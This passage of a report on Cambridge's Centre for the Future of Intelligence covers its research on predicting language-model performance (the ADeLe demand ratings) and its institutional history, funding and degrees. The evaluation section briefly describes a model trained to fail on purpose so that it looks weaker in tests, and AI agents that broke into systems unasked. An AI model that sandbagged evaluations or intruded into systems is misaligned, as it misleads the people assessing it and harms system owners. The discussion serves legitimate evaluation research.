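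The paper treats predictability as something people can measure. One measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time, purely at random. The best possible forecast is always 0.7, and its expected score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

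A perfect score is 0, but even the best forecaster can't remove the uncertainty that is part of the system. A system that always fails would also score 0, because anyone can predict its failures. Predictability alone is therefore not a useful goal, and the paper looks for a balance between predictability and success.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several generations of language models against this standard, including OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA. The tasks included adding numbers and solving anagrams. The work came mainly from Valencia, with Cambridge as the other university, so CFI deserves only part of the credit.

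Larger models and those trained to follow instructions got more answers right. Questions that people found hard were generally harder for the models too, but no questions were easy enough for the models to answer reliably. Even models that could solve very hard problems made mistakes on easy ones, where users would be least likely to check. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data scientist in Barcelona, explained to Science Media Centre Spain that older models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas newer ones tended to give plausible wrong answers.

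"Less reliable" in the title therefore has a narrow meaning. Newer models were more likely to answer a random question correctly, but in some ways it was harder for users to know which answers to trust. Wout Schellaert said in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision wouldn't solve the problem, because people rely too much on the models and don't recognise their errors.

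The models were already old when the paper came out in 2024. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded with dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now out of date as well. They called the examples anecdotal, and the examples can't show how common the faults are.

### Rating what a question demands

Lexin Zhou and Hernández-Orallo next worked on ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method for explaining and predicting such failures. Their paper, written with more than 20 others, appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. The figures below are from the preprint.

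Institutions disagree about who deserves credit for the study. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes it as led by Cambridge, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia and leaves Cambridge out. Seven of the preprint's 25 authors, including Zhou, Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, listed CFI as an affiliation, so CFI has a good claim to a large share of the credit.

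The method begins with the questions. Each one gets a rating from 0 to 5 on 18 scales:

- Eleven are for mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, working out what other people think, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.
- Five are for knowledge. Four of these cover branches of learning, such as natural science, and one covers everyday life.
- Two are for things that make a question harder without needing more ability: how unusual it is, and how long it takes.

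Another rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options, because a random guess is wrong three times out of four.

The rating for length deals with a common way of making tests harder. If a teacher puts ten simple sums into one question and gives a mark only if all ten are right, more pupils will fail, though the arithmetic is no harder. Benchmark designers often do this, and a low score can then look like a lack of ability.

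A written guide, or *rubric*, describes the levels of a scale and gives three example questions for each level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The designers also wanted a 4 in logic to be comparable to a 4 in chemistry. Their rule of thumb was that about one person in 10 could answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

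The rule doesn't fit all of Zhou and colleagues' own examples. In a famous puzzle for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be a level 0 question for quantitative reasoning and a level 4 question about other people's minds, yet most five-year-olds get it right. The levels are better understood as an ordering within each scale than as a claim about how many people would succeed.

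The collection has 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. People could rate a few hundred of them with these rubrics, but not all, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the full set. It produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

### Reading an ability from a curve

The researchers then give all the questions to a model and mark its answers. To measure one ability, they group the questions by their level on that ability's scale. They leave out any question rated higher on another scale, since a model might fail a logic question because it also requires degree-level chemistry. Then they plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

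An invented model has a logical ability of 4. One simple curve gives its chance of success at demand level *d* as 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − 4)), which produces the success rates below. Two companies each test the model's logic with 100 questions, but they choose different ones.

| Demand level | Chance of success | Questions in test A | Questions in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 80 | 0 |
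| 3 | 73% | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 0 | 80 |
| **Expected score** | | **85%** | **36%** |

One company could honestly report that the model reasons well and the other that it can't reason. The model's ability is 4 in either case. Unlike either score, this figure can also be used to predict that the model has about a 73% chance of correctly answering a new logic question at level 3.

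The same is true of real results. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if they had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40% but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3.

Most questions demand several abilities. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, however strong the third is. A developer can see from this comparison which ability to improve, but not from an average score.

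The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on almost every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time contain hardly any difficult questions. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, and this accounts for much of the argument about whether AI can reason.

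### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues built a small statistical model for each of 15 language models that uses a question's ratings to estimate the chance that the language model will answer correctly. They compared these statistical models with two methods that used the question's text. One used *embeddings*, which are standard numerical summaries of the words, and the other used a version of LLaMA that they had trained to make such predictions.

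The table gives the *AUROC*, a common measure of this kind of forecast. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong, with both picked at random. Guessing would score 0.5 on average and a perfect forecaster 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
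| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks the ratings did no better than a trained LLaMA, but building a forecaster from them took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training LLaMA took 300 hours on a specialised chip. The ratings were clearly better on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities were also more reliable, with an average error of about four percentage points on the left-out benchmarks, compared with twelve for LLaMA.

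An AUROC of 0.75 still means the forecaster puts the two questions in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Such a forecaster could help a company choose which of two models should handle a customer's question, but it isn't reliable enough to let a medical system work unsupervised.

The results were weakest for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on the left-out benchmarks, where the trained LLaMA scored 0.70. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, the corresponding figures were 0.83 and 0.74. Since most leading models are now reasoning models, the method's advantage may be smaller for current systems than the study's averages. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a shortage of very hard questions and expect a larger collection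 to improve them.

Microsoft claims "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC, which is a different measure from accuracy, and it comes from familiar tasks, which are an easier test than new ones.

### Newer models and agents

The 15 models in the preprint are now mostly of historical interest. The strongest was a December 2024 version of o1, which the researchers ran at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, so they may have underestimated it. Some of the patterns may stay relevant longer than the individual scores. Larger models had more knowledge, but the gains from the largest sizes were small. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics and, surprisingly, at identifying relevant information and modelling other people's minds. However, only about 300 questions tested the ability to model other people's minds.

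Microsoft reports similar gains for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, including in working out what a user wants. GPT-5 also did worse as the demands rose. Microsoft concludes that AI systems can reason up to a point, and that the method can find that point for each model.

The point where success falls to 50% is harder to find for stronger models. The scales have no upper limit, but the questions stop at level 5, with few good ones at that level. If a model still answers most of the level 5 questions correctly, its curve never falls to 50% within the data, and the researchers have to extend it. To do so, they assume that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and they give that assumed point half of the total weight when they fit the curve. An ability of 7 would therefore be mostly an extrapolation, unlike an ability of 4.3, which is measured. The researchers have proposed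 a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10, for the hardest questions.

People also increasingly use AI as agents that carry out long jobs, whereas the collection consists of single questions with short answers that another program can mark. CFI has a project on testing AI agents on data-science work, where an analyst has to find the right files, clean them, choose a method and notice when a result makes no sense. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). An agent that checks its own work could do much better. The rating for length captures some of this, but a rating of the instructions can't fully describe a job that changes as the agent acts.

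### Who rates the questions, and what they leave out

The method depends on how well GPT-4o rated the questions. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three people on each, and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the ones the people settled on averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before the discussion.

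All five were authors of the paper, so the check doesn't show that an outsider using the same rubrics would agree. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. It may rate questions as demanding partly because they are hard for it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the predictions independently support the ratings. That is a fair reply, since poor ratings wouldn't have predicted the results of the other 14 models.

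The predictions give weaker support for having 18 separate scales, since a forecaster using only the six most useful ones did nearly as well. Some scales also rise and fall together, especially learning and abstraction with the scales for critical thinking. The researchers answer that two abilities can be different even if most existing questions need both, just as height and weight are different although tall people tend to be heavier.

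The method so far covers only text, so it has no questions about vision, movement or navigation and can't measure much of what the Animal-AI arena was built to test. Few of the questions are about physical space or other people's intentions. The researchers also discarded questions with several valid answers and questions where two AI markers disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This was a sensible way to get clean data, but users ask many such questions, so predictions may be less accurate in everyday use.

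A model may have seen the test questions in its training, a problem called *contamination*. The arena's designers avoided it by keeping their tests secret. ADeLe's questions come from public benchmarks, so the researchers use the scale for how unusual a question is to address contamination. That rating is GPT-4o's guess at whether a question has appeared elsewhere, not a search of training data. The whole collection is now public, so a developer could train a future model on it, deliberately or by accident, which would make the model's ability scores too high.

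### Use by others, and severe risks

Other researchers have begun to use the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to pick smaller sets of questions, which makes testing cheaper. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, CFI and its partners at Microsoft and Princeton invite outsiders to send in results, add benchmarks and improve the rubrics. The clearest link to a company that builds and sells AI is with Microsoft, which paid for part of the research and whose staff helped write the paper.

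Microsoft says the method could become a standard framework for policymaking and security audits, but this is a hope rather than a report that governments use it. The scales grew out of a 2021 study of AI and jobs by Songül Tolan and colleagues, several of whom worked at the European Commission's research centre. They rated only whether a task needed an ability, and ADeLe added ratings of how much of the ability it needed.

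An ability score marks the point where a model is equally likely to succeed or fail, which makes it awkward for assessing catastrophic risk. A hospital needs a much higher success rate, but a criminal may need a much lower one because he can keep trying. If a model has a 10% chance of writing working malware, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An evaluator assessing whether a model is dangerous should therefore look at the whole curve, including the low end, where estimates are least certain.

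An AI system's behaviour also depends on its tendencies, which researchers call *propensities*. The AI agents that broke into computer systems without permission were able to do so, but they also did it without being asked. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors hopes to extend the method to propensities and use it in research on keeping AI under control, though he admits he is probably biased in its favour. Propensities will be harder to rate than abilities because a higher level isn't simply better. For example, an assistant can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

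Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could exploit the public rubrics by training a capable model to fail every question above a certain level, so that its results look like those of a weaker model. They suggest that a developer could use the same method honestly, to make a model refuse questions whose demands exceed a limit. This might work better than trying to remove dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it.

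## The Institute for Technology and Humanity and the money after the first grant

The Leverhulme Trust's core grant was for ten years from 2016, and in its rules for such centres, at least in 2018, the Trust warned applicants not to count on a second grant. CFI therefore needed other funding by 2026, and it needed Cambridge to want to keep it. Its place in the university became more secure in November 2023, when Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). Much less is public about its funding.

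### Why Cambridge joined three centres

ITH combines CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). It belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, as CFI already did. The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, gives the speed of technological change as the main reason for the merger. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within sixty days, and scientists were testing mRNA vaccines a few months after the Covid-19 outbreak. The university argued that making the best of such technologies takes historians, psychologists and ethicists as well as engineers.

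Stephen Cave, the institute's first director, made the case from history. He said earlier waves of technology had made people richer and more numerous, but the last industrial revolution also fuelled fascism, communism and colonial expansion, and produced the gases that now threaten the climate. He thought people in countries like Britain were used to rapid technological change but found it hard to imagine losing their peace and prosperity. He also argued that legislators who don't study where AI is heading may end up regulating technology that is already obsolete.

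CFI's founders had set it up seven years earlier to bring engineers and historians together for much the same reasons. The merger's main addition was CHIA, whose members build AI systems. CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, thought AI should adapt to people rather than the other way round. One of her doctoral students, Aleesha Hamid, was improving "eye typing", which lets paralysed people write by moving their eyes. Korhonen also wanted to extend language technology to at least a thousand more languages.

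| Centre | Subject | Example of its work | Leaders in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | The nature, ethics and effects of AI | Advice for designers of ethical AI | Rachel Adams, executive director; Stephen Cave, academic director |
| CSER | Threats to humanity's future | Nuclear war, pandemics and large volcanic eruptions | Sonja Amadae, director |
| CHIA | AI systems designed around people | Eye typing; AI for medical diagnosis | Anna Korhonen, director; Ramit Debnath, executive director |

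The names come from the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*. Little of CHIA's research is about catastrophic risk, although some is about AI safety. CHIA is useful to CFI more generally because a philosopher with a theory about trustworthy machines can now ask a colleague in the same institute whether anyone could build one.

It is hard to tell how often that happens. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About* credits "co-locating" the centres with encouraging collaboration, but people who share a building don't necessarily write together. Korhonen expected the centres to combine their expertise in teaching, and most of the visible results are there.

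The merger probably had an administrative purpose as well, though Cambridge didn't mention one. Small grant-funded centres can share a manager and other support staff, and the School can plan for one institute instead of three centres with different end dates. ITH listed 53 people in May 2026, 27 of them academic staff. A university would find it harder to let an institute of that size close than a single centre whose grant had run out.

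### New leaders at CFI and CSER

Cave managed CFI from 2016 and became sole director of ITH at its launch. By May 2026 he shared that job with Korhonen, and Rachel Adams had taken over as executive director of CFI and was also a research professor. ITH announced her arrival in the week she started, which was no later than 19 March 2026. Cave stayed on as academic director, a title Huw Price had held in 2015.

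CFI has therefore returned to its original arrangement, in which one person leads the research and another runs the centre. This makes sense if Cave has to spend much of his time on the institute. Adams had also run the Global Centre on AI Governance, so she had experience of keeping a research group going without a university's backing.

Adams's appointment is weak evidence about the future of CFI's work on severe risk. Adams writes mainly about inequality and Cave mainly about philosophy and culture, and neither came from technical AI safety. The centre's long-term research depends more on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI:FAR programme, as it did before she arrived.

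CSER, one of the joint programme's parent centres, has changed leaders more often. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over in the summer of 2023, after Ó hÉigeartaigh's two years as acting director. Amadae had replaced Connelly by May 2026.

### Two master's degrees and a doctorate

CFI taught no degree of its own when it opened. It now has three.

| Degree | Form | Start | Intended students |
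|---|---|---|---|
| MSt in AI Ethics and Society | Two years, part-time, partly online | October 2021 | People with jobs |
| MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | Three terms, full-time | 2023 | Future researchers, policymakers and industry staff |
| PhD in AI and Society | Research degree with a review after the first year | Not yet open in October 2025 | Future academics and other researchers |

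The MSt was the first master's degree in Britain on the responsible use of AI, according to *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity. CFI teaches it with the university's department for continuing education. Students work online and come to Cambridge for residential sessions, so they can keep their jobs. Dorian Peters, then an associate director of CFI, said in 2023 that the students included senior people from most of the major technology companies, as well as lawyers, artists, journalists and staff from city councils and the National Health Service.

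An MPhil student takes one core module and at least four electives, and can add a technical module on how AI systems work. Each student also writes essays of 4,000 and 8,000 words and a dissertation of up to 12,000, none tied to a particular module and each with individual supervision. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, the teaching includes role-played negotiations over international AI governance and debates where students try to find the truth together instead of winning.

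The MPhil covers nine broad areas, including AI safety and long-term risk, geopolitics, and digital minds. All students take the same core module, which makes the course a modest version of the founders' plan to study near-term and long-term concerns together. But students otherwise design their own route, so one could spend most of the year on controlling advanced AI and largely avoid nearer-term concerns such as race and gender, or do the reverse.

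The PhD is the newest of the three. In 2023 Peters said CFI was keen to have one soon. In October 2025 the University of Cambridge was still telling MPhil applicants that the centre had no doctoral programme and that they would have to apply to another faculty for a PhD. Applications for entry in October 2027 opened on 9 September 2026.

### What the degrees bring in

A research grant pays for a particular project and then ends, while student fees continue as long as students enrol. A centre can spend the fee income left after its costs on work that no funder has asked for.

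Public information about the amount is poor. Mastersportal, a commercial listing site, gives the MSt fee as £26,136 a year for home students and £39,198 a year for international ones. At those rates, 38 home students would bring in about £1 million a year, about as much as the core grant did. The site may have mistaken the price of the whole two-year course for an annual fee, in which case it would take 76 home students to raise that much.

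CFI would keep only part of any such sum. Its partner department presumably takes a share, the university has its own costs, and the dissertations need supervisors. An older CFI staff list includes five teaching fellows and a postgraduate coordinator. A master's course that covers its costs and supports one or two researchers would be a good result, but it wouldn't replace the core grant.

The degrees may matter more for the teaching posts they justify. A School can create a lectureship to teach students, whereas a research post usually ends with its grant. After the merger, six academics with teaching duties joined ITH, two in each centre. The two at CFI were Peters, who became assistant professor in ethical design, and Lucius Caviola, a social scientist who studies the psychology of moral decisions.

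Graduates also carry CFI's ideas into other institutions. Jai Patel, who took the MPhil in 2023–24, credited the course with helping him get a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. His comment appears on CFI's student recruitment page, which is unlikely to quote dissatisfied graduates. Even a few graduates in such jobs could give the centre more influence on the government than another report would.

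Teaching takes time from research and makes CFI depend on student demand. Applicants want to study AI ethics now, but in ten years they may prefer a course that doesn't exist yet. High fees also limit who can come. An African official of the kind Adams has worked with would have to pay the international rate unless someone else covered it, though Cambridge has some scholarships.

### After the core grant

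A short search found no announcement that the Leverhulme Trust had extended the core grant, and no new grant that would fund the centre as a whole. Either may exist, since universities don't announce everything. CFI may also still be spending the original money. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of the first researchers to start in April 2017, and funders often extend the deadline for projects that start late. It is only a guess that the Trust did so here.

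The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* appeals for money from philanthropic donors and companies, and members of the public can set up a direct debit. It says their support will ensure that CFI "has the resources needed" for its research. Many healthy university centres make similar appeals, so this one doesn't show that CFI is in financial trouble.

The funders that are on record pay for particular projects or people:

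- Stiftung Mercator's programme with Bonn should end in about 2027.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 recommendation was for AI:FAR alone.
- The Templeton World Charity Foundation's project on AI stories ended in 2022.
- One researcher on the older staff list held a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research.

Replacing the core grant with a permanent endowment paying £1 million a year would take £25 million at a 4% return, two and a half times the original award. CFI is more likely to rely on a mixture of project grants, fellowships, fees and gifts.

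That mixture gives other people more say over what the centre studies. The core grant let CFI's leaders start projects they thought important, whereas project funders start with their own interests. This could favour research on severe risk, because several wealthy donors care about AI safety and few care about how films portray robots. It could also disfavour that research if most of the money came from students who wanted careers in corporate ethics.

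Companies could pay for much more, but CFI's members examine companies' hiring software, chatbots and claims about safety. Microsoft has already openly paid for part of the research on predicting what AI models can do. A gift to the centre would be more awkward than a contribution to one paper, because every later finding about the donor's products would come from a centre that relied on the donor's money.

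### Why Oxford is missing

CFI no longer lists its Oxford spoke, but some pages elsewhere still do. Price named the Oxford Martin School as a partner, and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy also lists it as a partner.

There seems to be no public explanation for the change. The most likely one is that Oxford closed the group behind the spoke, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), on 16 April 2024. By July 2024 CFI's website mentioned only Berkeley and Imperial.

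The dates fit, but they don't prove the connection. The Oxford group's share of the grant could have run out earlier, and a website can be years out of date. Oxford also has other people working on AI, so CFI could have looked for a new partner there, but perhaps it had no money left to offer one.

Oxford's departure matters because its spoke and Stuart Russell's at Berkeley focused most on very powerful AI. The Imperial spoke has closer everyday links with Cambridge. In 2023 Peters was spending two days a week there, helping engineers use CFI's ideas about wellbeing and autonomy. Since Oxford left, AI:FAR has done more of the long-term research that the founders planned to share among several universities.

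### The advantages of a humanities host

CFI works in a School of Arts and Humanities, though a group studying severe AI risk could also work in a computer science department, a think tank, a company or a charity. CFI's supporters can point to academic standing, permanent posts, a wide range of disciplines and income from teaching. The teaching income is real but probably modest, and the other three advantages vary a good deal.

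Academic standing is the advantage hardest to credit to the humanities. A minister takes a call from Ó hÉigeartaigh partly because of his Cambridge post, and would probably still take it if that post were in the engineering department. Awarding Cambridge degrees is also an advantage over a think tank, but any part of the university could do it.

The promise of permanent posts has been only partly kept. Some people have made the lasting careers that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for in 2015. He and Cave have been in Cambridge since the beginning, and Shahar Avin was an assistant research professor at CSER in 2026. But several of CFI's best-known researchers, including Eleanor Drage and Tomasz Hollanek, have the same "research" title, and grants usually pay for such posts at Cambridge.

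Even teaching posts can be temporary. CHIA advertised two fixed-term assistant professorships to lead its new MPhil and PhD, with the first students due in October 2025 (ELLIS, *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)*). ITH has given CFI more academic posts, but the centre still has some staff on temporary contracts.

The range of disciplines is the best argument for the host. Because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre, runs the Master of Studies, no single department decides what the degree covers. Research benefits in the same way, since few computer science departments would have given anyone time to count the characters who create AI in a century of films.

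History can be especially useful for understanding severe risks. Connelly, who wrote a book on declassified American secrets, argued that secrecy is itself a danger. People who want to govern AI could learn from the first years of nuclear weapons, but governments still keep much of that history classified. He proposed using machine learning on a large collection of declassified documents to see whether millions of harmless fragments together reveal something a government meant to hide. The answer would also matter for AI, because a model that can assemble such fragments could help spies as well as historians.

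A humanities host doesn't exclude technical people, either. Korhonen, whose centre does the institute's most technical work, is a professor of natural language processing in Cambridge's faculty of languages and linguistics. CFI, where José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues researched how to predict AI performance, also employs literary scholars. The researchers got much of their technical help from Valencia and Microsoft, though, so CFI couldn't have done the work alone.

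### Computing power and slow procedures

The first argument against the host concerns equipment. A UKRI competition gives an idea of the scale that technical AI research now needs. It offered one new British laboratory up to £40 million, plus two million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 228 chips running day and night. At an assumed £2 an hour, the computing alone would cost £4 million a year, four times CFI's annual core grant.

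If the Trust's later rules applied to CFI, the centre could spend at most £250,000 a year of that grant on anything other than staff, which was too little to train large models.

How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on the research. Drage and Kerry McInerney studied recruitment companies using web pages, which took patience but little computing power. The people who test AI systems at CFI mostly use models that others have already trained, and their forecasts take very little computing power. Other questions need more than CFI has. For example, to find out how a dangerous behaviour develops during training, a researcher may have to train many versions of a model and compare them. CFI has archived its project on value alignment, although there is no evidence that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

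Universities are also slow. Most of CFI's first researchers were due to start sixteen months after the Leverhulme award was announced, and the doctoral programme took longer to arrange. Such delays matter more in AI than in most subjects because a proposal to study the best available model may be out of date before the researcher arrives.

Both complaints apply to universities in general, however. A computer science department has more machines than a humanities school, but it still has far less computing power than the leading companies, and its job advertisements go through similar committees. The evidence supports the claim that large-scale technical work is difficult at a university, but it gives much less reason to think the School of Arts and Humanities is a worse place for it than another part of Cambridge.

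### Where people went

Companies hired some of CFI's founding leaders. Zoubin Ghahramani, the first deputy director, became chief scientist at Uber in 2017 and later moved to Google. Murray Shanahan, who led the Imperial spoke, joined DeepMind in 2017 and kept a post at Imperial. Russell stayed at Berkeley, where in 2016 he had started a centre on keeping AI under human control.

Ghahramani was a professor of engineering and Shanahan's post was in computing, so the companies were competing with technical departments, not humanities ones. Pay was probably one reason for the moves, since AI companies often pay several times a university salary. Computing power and the chance to work on the strongest systems may have been just as important, though outsiders can't easily separate these motives.

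In 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the centre who co-directs AI:FAR, took a job at Google DeepMind with the title "Philosopher", starting in May. Mint's *Who is Henry Shevlin?* reports that he will work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence, and will continue at Cambridge part-time. He said he was glad to have "the resources and urgency that come with being inside" a leading laboratory.

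That remark is some evidence that philosophers can feel the distance from the laboratories too. Shevlin was CFI's associate director for education, and his move also leaves the centre with less of his time when it needs him to teach. But a leading AI company wanted a philosopher who had spent years at a humanities-led centre, which suggests that the centre's kind of expertise is useful to the people building AI.

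Shevlin's two jobs give CFI a link to DeepMind and a conflict of interest. Much of his research is about whether people will come to see chatbots as conscious, and his new employer makes chatbots. Readers of his future Cambridge papers will have to bear this in mind, even if he is scrupulous.

Jess Whittlestone left AI:FAR in 2021 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Her move doesn't fit the usual explanation that people leave for technical salaries. A policy researcher may find it easier to influence a government from an organisation that exists to do so.

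Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI, moved in the other direction, from New York University to CHIA, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin, who led most of the joint work on severe risk, have stayed in Cambridge. These are a few well-known people, and a proper comparison would need the destinations of everyone who has worked at CFI.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

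FHI, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005, is a warning for a research group in a humanities faculty. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended up to about £13.4 million for it over three years, more than CFI's core grant over ten, though much of the sum depended on successful hiring. According to the institute's closing statement, it met "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The statement gives only the institute's side, and a philosophy faculty might reasonably wonder why it should manage a large group whose work was often not philosophy. CFI is probably safer, because its academic director helps run the institute it belongs to, and because its master's courses give Cambridge a reason to keep it, whereas FHI taught no degree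 of its own.
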